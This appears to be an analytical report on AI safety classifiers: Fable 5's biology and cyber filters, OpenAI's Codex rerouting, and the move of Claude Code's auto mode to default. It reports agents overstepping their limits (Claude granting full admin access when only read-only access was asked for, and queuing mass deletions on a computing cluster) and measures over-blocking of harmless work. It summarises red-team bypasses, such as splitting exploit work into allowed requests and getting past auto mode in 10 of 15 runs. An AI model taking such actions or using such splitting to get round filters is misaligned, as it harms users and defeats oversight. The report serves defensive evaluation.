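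Fable 5's biology filter blocked even high-school exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, tried the model on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall rate of 36% depends on how many biology questions the test included, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. But the high-school biology result fits Anthropic's later statement that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

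Fable 5 also answered all 15 of the test's computer-security questions, but Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told CSO that it had rerouted routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics. A textbook question about security is probably easier to tell from an attack than a request to examine a real system is.

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the cybersecurity filter and have Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that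 several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new, broader cybersecurity classifier, the first major change to the filter after launch. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

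On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter, which had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5. The original filter had been in use for only about 40 days because of the suspension.

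Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous filter. The new permission to look for vulnerabilities covered source code but not compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 kept strong filters in both fields when it came out on November 9. Five months after the first launch, Anthropic had made everyday questions much easier to ask, but professionals in these fields still had to apply for full access.

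### What the 85% and 60% reductions measure

Both figures measure how often the filters fire, so neither is a false positive rate. Anthropic described the first figure in August as a drop in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September as a drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. An average also hides differences between users. In a hypothetical example, a medical student who used to get 20 fallbacks a month might now get three, while a virologist might still get 20.

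The 60% reduction comes partly from a change in policy. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish. "Dual use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, evading detection | Block |
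| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until it can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analyzing logs | Allow |

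If Anthropic moves a kind of work from a blocked category to an allowed one, interventions fall even if the classifier is no more accurate.

Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times and the new one 40 times on the same work. If 30 of the old filter's interventions were on vulnerability searches that the policy now allows, the policy change alone would reduce the count to 70. The remaining drop from 70 to 40, a 43% reduction, would come from a better classifier or a different threshold.

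A developer can separate the two effects by testing both filters on work that was allowed under both policies. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a similar test, in which the company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, so the improvement didn't come only from the policy change. Fable 5.1 still blocked more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic says it chose a more cautious setting because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

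### How Anthropic narrowed the biology filter

Anthropic's biology classifier learns from examples based on a written set of rules, which the company calls a constitution. Narrowing the filter took several weeks and had five steps:

1. Rewrite the rules to describe in detail the harmless uses that the filter should allow.
2. Get feedback on the changes from experts inside and outside the company.
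3. Develop new training data from the revised rules.
4. Retrain the classifier on that data.
5. Check that it still generally flags harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

Raising the threshold would have been quicker, but it would have let through whichever blocked requests scored lowest, possibly including a weapons question disguised as homework. Rewriting the rules let Anthropic choose what to allow, such as questions about lab results, while keeping virology blocked. The retrained classifier can still make new mistakes. Once it allows medical questions, attackers have a reason to disguise dangerous requests as medical ones.

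The final check is therefore essential, but Anthropic's announcement gave no false negative rate for the biology filter before or after the change. Suppose, for illustration, that the old filter caught 99 of 100 dangerous requests and the new one caught 95. Misses would have risen fivefold, even with the same 85% reduction in fallbacks.

Anthropic published more about the narrower cybersecurity filter. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's internal test of how many harmful examples they flag. That is reassuring, but a test with scores already at the maximum can't detect a small loss of protection on harder cases. An automated attacker that could retry after each block did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

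Outside testers also tried to break the new filter. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers divided the work into requests that the policy allows, such as fixing a weakness and writing a test for the fix. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions and obtained useful information on two.

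These results suggest that the narrower filter didn't make serious attacks easy, but they don't measure how often it misses attacks in live traffic. The ten sessions also show a problem with narrowing any filter, which is that each newly allowed task may be harmless by itself but gives an attacker another piece to combine with others.

### Why Anthropic started broad

Anthropic started with a broad filter because it feared catastrophic misuse in biology and didn't want to delay the whole model by weeks or months. This let programmers, lawyers and most other users have the model in the meantime. Shadow mode would not have helped, because Anthropic couldn't have taken back a dangerous answer.

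Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch, but it still chose to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless.

Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin. The margin catches some dangerous requests that a narrower filter would miss. It also provides some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only nearly harmless work. Anthropic classed the technique in the Amazon report as part of this margin, meaning routine defensive work that the filter blocked as a precaution. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but its finding that other models could do the same things supports that classification.

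Starting with a broad filter also makes its mistakes easier to find, because most of them are false positives rather than misses. If someone is allowed to read the flagged requests, the developer can see fairly quickly which subjects the filter should stop flagging.

With a fallback, most people the filter wrongly blocks are no worse off than if the developer had withheld the new model, because they get an answer from the model they would otherwise have used. This is less true of someone whose task stops halfway when the filter fires, or who has already reorganized their work around the new model.

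### What users and evaluators lost

A broad filter can drive away customers whose work it keeps interrupting. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. This is one founder's account, and his company benefits when customers use several models. But if frustrated users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the number of flags overstates how much protection the broad filter provides.

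Text the user didn't write can also trigger the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the filter examines everything Fable reads, including files, web search results and saved memories. If a user turns off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation so they can edit the message or choose a weaker model. But editing the message won't help if the text that triggered the filter is in a file the agent has to read.

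Some users also have to pay for requests that were wrongly blocked. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output appears if the block came from its classifiers for biology, AI development or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. The company says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, so fewer innocent users pay than if it also charged for cybersecurity blocks.

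Independent evaluators could no longer be sure which model they were testing. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so before the June suspension evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

An evaluator could count refused questions as failures or have the weaker model answer them. Vals AI, a testing company, published scores both ways:

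| Test | Including Opus 4.8's answers | Counting refusals as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score dropped by almost 38 points, moving Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions also obscures this contrast, because the filter barely mattered to most users but could make the new model nearly useless to a scientist.

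Neither column measures what Fable 5 could do without a filter. The first includes another model's work, and the second counts questions that Fable 5 never got to answer. Leaving out the flagged questions doesn't fix this, because the remaining ones may be easier or harder than those flagged. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The switch may have lowered the second rate, but the two rates also come from different tasks.

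The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic can also change the filters at any time, so a published score may stop applying to the product people use. Evaluators can reduce confusion by reporting the test date, the share of questions that fell back, and separate scores for the two models. A developer could also let trusted evaluators test the unfiltered model to measure its abilities separately from those of the public version.

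### How OpenAI rerouted cybersecurity requests

OpenAI also enforced a filter before it was sure how well the filter worked. On February 5, 2026, it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its policy for severe risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI described its extensive safeguards as a precaution (Fortune, 2026).

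OpenAI warned that its automated classifiers for suspicious activity might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), when a classifier fired, Codex sent the whole request to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests there until the user went through OpenAI's verification program or the restriction expired. A developer with several false positives could therefore lose access to the better model even for unrelated work.

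Users didn't always realize they had been switched. In *Ask HN*, a February discussion thread, a paying user reported that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. By the end of April, according to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request.

The gap between the main model and the fallback can also grow if the developer doesn't update the fallback. In July, Vaughan (2026) found that flagged requests still went to GPT-5.2, although the main model was by then GPT-5.6 Sol. In February, a false positive had moved users back only to the previous version. Anthropic upgraded its biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and kept Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

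For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI introduced a gentler response, in which a flagged request may take longer while it goes through additional checks. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. Waiting suits an agent working overnight, since a short delay may matter less than a worse answer. OpenAI can still withhold the content.

False positives continued. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) listed ordinary defensive tasks that had triggered the filter, such as reviewing how a project stores passwords or checking a known vulnerability in third-party code. Vaughan had earlier found dozens of complaints about wrong flags on Codex's public issue tracker. These examples and complaints show which kinds of work the filter wrongly flags, but not how often.

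### When starting broad is the better choice

A developer with an imprecise filter can launch with a broad setting, launch with a narrow one, or withhold the model until the filter improves. Starting broad is the best of these if it meets two conditions:

- **Compared with a narrow filter:** the extra harm it prevents is greater than the loss from the extra harmless requests it blocks.
- **Compared with withholding the model:** the value of the requests it allows is greater than the harm that still gets through.

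Suppose, as an invented example, that users make a million harmless requests a week and that a better filter will take six weeks. The broad filter would block 30,000 of these requests each week and the narrow one 1,000. Assume that a blocked user still gets the old model's answer, that each harmless request answered by the new model instead is worth one unit of value, and that a single catastrophic misuse would do 10 billion units of harm.

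| Choice | Value over six weeks, before counting misuse |
| --- | --- |
| Withhold the model | 0 |
| Launch with the broad filter | 5,820,000 |
| Launch with the narrow filter | 5,994,000 |

The broad filter gives up 174,000 units compared with the narrow one. It is the better choice if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe during those six weeks by more than about 1 in 57,000. It is also better than withholding the model if the remaining chance of a catastrophe is below about 1 in 1,700. Nobody can measure such small chances reliably, but the calculation gives the thresholds at which the best choice changes.

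If the broad filter blocked 30% of harmless requests instead of 3%, it would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by ten times as much, or about 1 in 5,600, to be worthwhile. Starting broad therefore works best when the dangerous subject is a small, recognizable part of the traffic, as biology is for a general-purpose model. If a company sells an agent to biologists, the same filter would block most use of the product.

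A broad filter is easier to justify if it sends flagged requests to a good fallback model than if it refuses them or stops long jobs.

How much harm the filter prevents also depends on whether the new model offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere. If other public models can find the same vulnerability, blocking the request prevents little harm. For the same reason, the fallback model must be less able to help attackers than the new one.

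These conditions usually don't hold for a filter that stops a coding agent from deleting the wrong files. Deletions and similar commands are part of ordinary programming, so a broad filter would interrupt many sessions. Users can also often restore deleted files from backups. Shadow mode or a narrow filter is usually a better start, along with blocks on the few actions that would be disastrous, such as deleting a production database.

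A broad filter also needs a credible plan for narrowing it. The developer needs access to enough flagged requests to find the mistakes, people who can judge those requests, and a set of dangerous cases for comparing the old and new versions. Without a deadline, a broad filter can easily become permanent, because staff may fear blame for letting through one dangerous request more than for blocking thousands of harmless ones. Anthropic promised at launch to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, but set no date or target rate. A developer could instead commit to reviewing the filter every month and publishing its flag rate by subject and its miss rate on a fixed set of dangerous cases.

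## Deciding when a filter becomes the default

A developer whose filter began as an option, or in shadow mode, eventually has to decide whether to turn it on for everyone who hasn't chosen otherwise. This promotion to default affects people who never asked for the filter. Those who opted in probably read about it, expected some mistakes and know where to switch it off. They may also have chosen it because it suited their work, so error rates measured on them may not apply to everyone else.

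### Criteria for promotion

The developer should first write down which alternatives the filter must outperform. The alternative is no filter for someone who skips all permission checks, their own review for someone who approves each action, and the previous version for someone already using the filter. A filter can outperform one of these and not another. Making the filter the default mostly affects people who never changed the setting, so the most important comparison is with what those people have now. In Claude Code, that was manual approval.

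The comparison should cover everything that changes with the setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. More guessing by the agent could leave the user worse off, even if the filter judges each command better than the user would.

A filter can outperform a very bad alternative and still make too many errors to become the default, so the developer also needs a ceiling on each error rate. One ceiling isn't enough because the developer can easily lower one rate by raising the other. The developer should choose both ceilings before seeing the results, using the break-even ratio and the review budget as a starting point.

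The developer needs a fixed set of dangerous cases to measure how many the filter misses, and its own incidents are a good source. Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes, for example, includes uploading an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster and attempting changes to a production database. A few actions are so harmful that the developer shouldn't rely on an average miss rate for them. It should list these separately and require the filter to catch every test case.

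Outside testers look for failures that the filter's own developers didn't think of. Apollo Research, a research company, tested auto mode before it became the default. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists design questions that the work raised, such as whether a filter should block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early interrupts more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to catch harmful changes. Testers whom the developer pays are less independent than they look, because they may want more work from the same client, but a contract that lets them publish bad results helps.

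A team can rely on a rollback only if it has tested it. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, after which new sessions start in manual mode. Administrators can also disable it for a whole company, but when the default took effect in August, doing so didn't stop sessions that were already running, so an agent working overnight would have stayed in auto mode until its session ended. Anthropic fixed this around the end of August. Testing the rollback before launch, with some long sessions running, would expose a gap like this.

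Users need notice of the change because they may rely on the old behavior. Someone who used the permission prompt to check which branches an agent was about to delete needs to know that the prompt will no longer appear. An opt-out protects people whose work differs from the average, such as an engineer who reads every command. It makes sense when users bear most of the risk themselves, but much less so for a filter against weapons research, where the users who most want to opt out may be the ones it should stop.

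The people who built the filter know it best, but they also want to launch it, so they shouldn't make the final decision alone. Someone with no stake in the launch date should check the results against the limits the developer wrote down earlier. Within a customer's organization, the administrator should decide. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists six questions for organizations adopting the tool, and the first is which permission mode is the default for each group of employees and who may change it. Users can then choose within the administrator's limits. The organization should set some limits that users can't loosen, because an agent might delete the branches of colleagues who have no say in the user's choice.

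### Auto mode from preview to default

Auto mode went from a preview to a default in less than five months. The dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), its update digest *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, the August announcement and the current documentation.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use auto mode | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 24 | Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days | Opt-in research preview |
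| May 18–22 | Pro plan added | Opt-in |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users | Generally available, still opt-in |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Default |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps on the same plans | Default, rolling out |
| By November 12 | Interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider | Default |

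In March, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where an agent's mistakes can do only limited damage. It warned that the filter might miss risky actions when the user's intent was unclear or when the filter had too little information about the user's systems. After auto mode became the default, Anthropic's documentation did not require isolation and described a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defense. The filter had improved by then, but making auto mode the default also put it on many ordinary computers that hold passwords and unsaved work.

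Anthropic announced the change on August 7, a week before it took effect, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that it was live. Claude Code displayed a notice the first time a session started under the new default. In VS Code the notice stayed until the user dismissed it, but in the terminal it appeared only once, at the top of the session, where it is easy to miss. Users could leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut or set another default. Anthropic also stopped charging these users for the classifier's extra computation.

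People who had already chosen a different mode kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. This respected their choice, but it also applied to people who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks, who by Anthropic's own reasoning had the most to gain from auto mode.

Anthropic left Enterprise customers on the old default in August so that their administrators could review the change. Individuals and small teams got only a week's notice, and few of them have security staff to evaluate a filter. But a mistake at a large company can affect many more people, which is a good reason to convert large companies last.

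The October rollout extended the default beyond programming. Anthropic said it had used its test results to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in its announcement came only from Claude Code. An agent in a general-purpose app may send e-mail or change a calendar instead of editing code, and the published error rates are weak evidence of how well the filter handles that work. A developer moving a filter into a new product should first measure its error rates there.

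By November, these sessions still started with manual approval:

- **Health data:** organizations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records.
- **Scripts and custom agents:** runs started by a script, or through Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, if the developer hasn't set a mode. Nobody is there to approve anything, so Claude Code denies whatever needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to grant it.
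- **Older models:** sessions using models that auto mode doesn't support, such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.
- **Sessions where someone has turned it off:** Anthropic, an administrator or the user can do this.

### The evidence behind the August decision

Anthropic spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and reported that the filter matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. The most direct evidence was a study of 1,053 paid testers. The other three tests have different weaknesses.

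Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how harmful its actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more out of 10, such as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

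These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm was across all sessions. As a hypothetical example, if the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look worse overall if its sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. That is possible, because an agent that runs longer takes more actions that could trigger a flag. If the flag rates were similar, auto mode's advantage would be real, and even larger per action. Anthropic didn't publish the flag rates or the number of sessions.

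Users also chose their own mode in May and June, and some, like Chad Kunsman at Gusto, chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. If many people choose manual approval for riskier work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the two modes are equally safe. The bias could also run the other way, since people who insist on manual approval may be more careful than average.

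Random assignment would remove this problem, and a change of default is a good time to use it. The developer takes the accounts that have never chosen a mode and gives a random half of them the new default a month early. It then grades a random sample of sessions from both halves, whether or not anything flagged them. It should compare the groups as assigned, even if some users switch back. The developer would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in serious harm from 1 in 1,000 sessions to 1 in 2,000 (invented rates). A model would have to do most of the grading, with people checking a sample.

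The same self-selection affects Anthropic's claim that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. Productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode.

Over two weeks, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether Anthropic's auto mode caught them. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got through, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested the new version on both the shared attacks and attacks Anthropic had never received, and the combined miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

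The combined figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had seen some of those attacks before fixing the filter. The unshared attacks are more informative. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 unshared attacks, the new one would miss six of those 12 and about two of the other 88, or nearly 8% in total. So most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. But the same testers made both sets, and a different team might find weaknesses that neither set covers.

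Anthropic didn't report how the changes affected false positives. A developer can always reduce misses by making a filter stricter, so a retest like this should include harmless sessions too. The extra information may well have reduced both kinds of error, since it helps a classifier recognize that a destination is private or that a command won't destroy anything. Apollo recommends repeating such tests whenever the developer releases a new version of the filter or the agent's model becomes more dangerous.

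**Trajectory Labs' prompt injections.** The 720 failed attempts on each of the three Claude models using auto mode came from 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or fraud.

If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate against a given model could still be as high as 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome, so it is safer to count only 72 observations, which means attempts could succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

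The test provides almost no evidence about what the filter contributed. The same models without it had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode had done nothing, the testers would still have had about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes. The result suggests that these models resist such attacks well, which is good news for users, but it is a poor reason to choose one permission mode over another.

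The scenarios were also fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something works. They had been tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, and were not adapted to the newer models or to auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in late August in 10 of 15 runs with an attack from outside the test set, and Anthropic reportedly replied that the filter is a best-effort safeguard and not a security guarantee.

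Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, had expressed similar doubts the day after the announcement. He agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would recognize a malicious software package if installing it looked like a routine step in setting up a project. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attacker took control. That limits the damage even when the filter fails, though it also rules out some useful work.

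Anthropic also described three dangerous actions that auto mode had blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In another, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control. These cases show that the filter can prevent expensive mistakes, but to judge how reliably it does so, we would need a count of the dangerous actions it allowed in the same period.

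The largest gap in the evidence is on false positives. The announcement gave no new rate, only Gusto's share of sessions with a denial, so the last public rate was still the 0.4% from March. The announcement also didn't discuss the outside test by Ji and colleagues, public since April, which found far higher rates of both false positives and false negatives on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

### Whether beating an inattentive person is enough

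Anthropic compared auto mode with how people actually behave, and there is a good case for this baseline because few people are as attentive as a careful expert. In the tester study, auto mode stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. If a developer waits to make a filter the default until it is as good as a careful expert, most users have weaker protection in the meantime.

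The comparison assumes, though, that agents attempt equally many dangerous actions in both modes. People who no longer have to approve each step may give agents longer and riskier jobs. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the study and people missed 86%, so auto mode would lose its advantage if agents attempted nearly eight times as many dangerous actions in that mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The number of dangerous actions may not have risen ninefold, since a user who approved every prompt also let the agent carry on. But unattended work has clearly grown, so a developer should measure total harm as well as the share of dangerous actions the filter catches.

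A default filter also makes the same mistakes for everyone. An 11% miss rate could mean that every attack has an 11% chance of success, or that 11% of attacks succeed every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds an attack that works can use it on every user. People vary more in what they miss, so a trick that fools one person may not fool the next. Shared mistakes are a serious concern for prompt injection but a minor one for accidental deletions, which nobody is trying to disguise.

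Another objection is that developers are partly responsible for reviewers' inattention, because people approve carelessly when they get dozens of prompts with little explanation. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers stopped far more bad requests when the screen also organized the relevant evidence. A filter should therefore have to outperform the best review that people can realistically sustain, which may be much better than the review they give with current prompts.

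For ordinary programming, where users can undo most mistakes, beating the average user seems a reasonable standard for a default that anyone can turn off. But where one mistake could be disastrous, the filter should be compared with a careful expert, and it also has to meet an absolute limit. Consistent with this, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. However, the default applies to those systems too unless someone changes the setting. A developer could detect work on a production system and offer to return to manual approval, so that safety doesn't depend on the user remembering the advice.

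### A statistical gate

If a filter becomes the default whenever its measured error rate is below the ceiling, a filter whose true rate is slightly above the ceiling will sometimes pass by chance. A stricter rule is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the error rate and make the filter the default only if the upper end is below the ceiling.

This example uses an invented ceiling of 0.5% on false positives. The first row below is Anthropic's March test, and the second is a hypothetical test with the same false-positive rate and four times as many actions.

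| Test | Measured rate | Upper end of the 95% interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 false blocks in 10,000 actions | 0.4% | 0.54% | Fails |
| 160 false blocks in 40,000 actions | 0.4% | 0.47% | Passes |

The first filter may be just as good as the second, but the developer hasn't yet shown that it is. With 10,000 actions, a filter passes only if it makes 36 or fewer false blocks. A filter whose true rate is 0.4% has about a 30% chance of passing. With 40,000 actions, the limit is 172 and that chance rises to about 84%. A developer can use this calculation to choose the test size before starting.

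The filter must pass a similar test on misses. If the ceiling were 20% (also an invented figure), a filter with auto mode's measured miss rate of 17% would have to be tested on more than 700 dangerous cases to pass, and Anthropic had 52.

Clustered errors make these intervals too narrow. If the 40,000 actions gave only as much information as 13,000 independent ones, the upper end of the interval would rise to 0.52% and the filter would fail. The developer can account for clustering by treating each session or user, rather than each action, as one unit when calculating the interval.

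Repeated checks also weaken the gate. Suppose a filter's actual false positive rate is exactly at the ceiling. A single test has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing it. If the developer tests it on five separate batches of data and accepts any pass, the chance rises to about 12%. If the developer instead checks five times as a single collection of data grows, the chance is only about 7%, because each check reuses data from the earlier ones. Trying several versions of a filter on the same data and promoting the best one causes a similar problem.

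The simplest correction is to decide in advance how many checks there will be and divide the allowed chance of error among them. With five checks, each gets 0.5% instead of 2.5%, which means using a 99% interval. The upper end for 160 false blocks in 40,000 actions is then 0.49%, so the filter narrowly passes the 0.5% limit. With 20 planned checks, the upper end would be slightly over 0.5% and the filter would fail. More refined methods save most of the allowed error for the last check and need less extra data. A developer that only wants to watch for disasters can check as often as it likes, provided that an early check can stop the rollout but never approve it.

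A test result applies to the version tested. Trajectory Labs used version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July, and Soldani was checking version 2.1.322 by November 12. Most updates between those versions probably didn't affect the filter, but some did. Users can also now choose a different model to run the classifier, and the published error rates don't apply to that model.

### A sample promotion checklist

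This checklist is for a filter on a coding agent whose users currently approve actions by hand. The numbers are invented, and a developer should replace them with limits based on the harm each kind of error does.

| Check | Pass mark | Who confirms it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Less total harm than manual approval, in a trial that assigns users at random | Evaluation staff who didn't build the filter |
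| False positives | Upper end of the interval below 0.5% overall and below 2% for each major kind of work | Evaluation staff |
| Misses | Upper end below 20% on at least 750 dangerous cases, with no misses on the list of disastrous actions | Evaluation staff |
| Statistics | The developer fixed the ceilings, test size and number of checks before collecting data | A statistician or other independent reviewer |
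| Version | The tests used the same classifier, instructions and settings that users will get | Release engineer |
| Outside tests | Two outside groups tested the filter, at least one adapted its attacks to it, and both may publish | The outside testers |
| Way back | In a rehearsal, staff returned every running session to manual approval within an hour | Operations staff |
| Notice | Users hear a week ahead and again in their first session, including which prompts will disappear and any added cost | Product staff |
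| Opt-out | One step turns the filter off, and the choice survives updates | Product staff, after trying it on a fresh installation |
| Exclusions | Each setting that stays on manual approval has a written reason and a review date | Security staff |
| Decision | A named person with no stake in the launch date signs the record and sets a review 30 days after launch | That person |

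## Correcting and withdrawing a filter after it becomes the default

A filter can pass every test before it becomes the default and still go wrong afterwards, because users take on different work, attackers find wordings that get through, and the developer keeps updating the filter. The developer has to notice when error rates change, find out why, and quickly undo a bad update.

### What to watch after launch

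Most live traffic is unlabeled, so the developer relies on signals that software can count, such as the flag rate, repeated denials, users switching the filter off, and users' reports and appeals. The developer needs to break these down by product, filter version and type of customer, because false alarms can multiply for one group while the overall average holds steady.

| What changes | Likely cause | What to check first |
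| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags jump within hours of a release, only on the new version | A bad update | Whether the previous version flags the same actions |
| Flags climb over weeks in some groups, with no release | Drift in the traffic, such as new tools | A labeled sample of those groups' flags |
| Flags jump on a few accounts, with many similar requests | An attack, or a customer's new automated job | The requests, or the customer's explanation if only the customer may read them |
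| Flags drop suddenly everywhere | A fault that stops the filter from firing | Whether the filter still catches planted dangerous cases |
| Repeated denials rise but the flag rate doesn't | Agents have stopped finding another way after a block | Recent changes to the agent or to the denial message |
| More users switch the filter off | False alarms, delays or a confusing notice | How many blocks those users had beforehand |

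The developer can tell a bad update from drift by keeping the previous version running in shadow mode on a sample of traffic. If only the new version's flag rate rises, the update is probably the cause. If both rise, the traffic has changed. This comparison doesn't detect successful attacks, because an attack that gets past the filter raises no flags. To detect those, the developer needs regular planted cases and reports of real incidents.

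Customers also change their own settings, so a jump in denials at one company may have nothing to do with the developer's last release. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He intended the extra denials this causes. OpenAI likewise lets companies customize the policy that Auto-review applies in Codex.

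A falling flag rate can be misleading if users are switching the filter off. In the earlier invented example, 90% of sessions had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the other 10% had a rate of 3.1%, for an average of 0.4%. If half of the second group switched the filter off, the average would fall to about 0.26% without any improvement in the filter.

Software bugs can make a filter block too much or too little. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of posts wrongly removed from its platforms for a very brief period in late 2025. Earlier that year, another bug had reduced the number of posts Facebook acted on under its policy on organized hate (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). Developers can easily miss such bugs in figures that cover long periods. If false positives doubled for two days, the quarterly total would rise by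 only about 2%, so developers should check the counts at least daily.

### YouTube's move to automated removal in 2020

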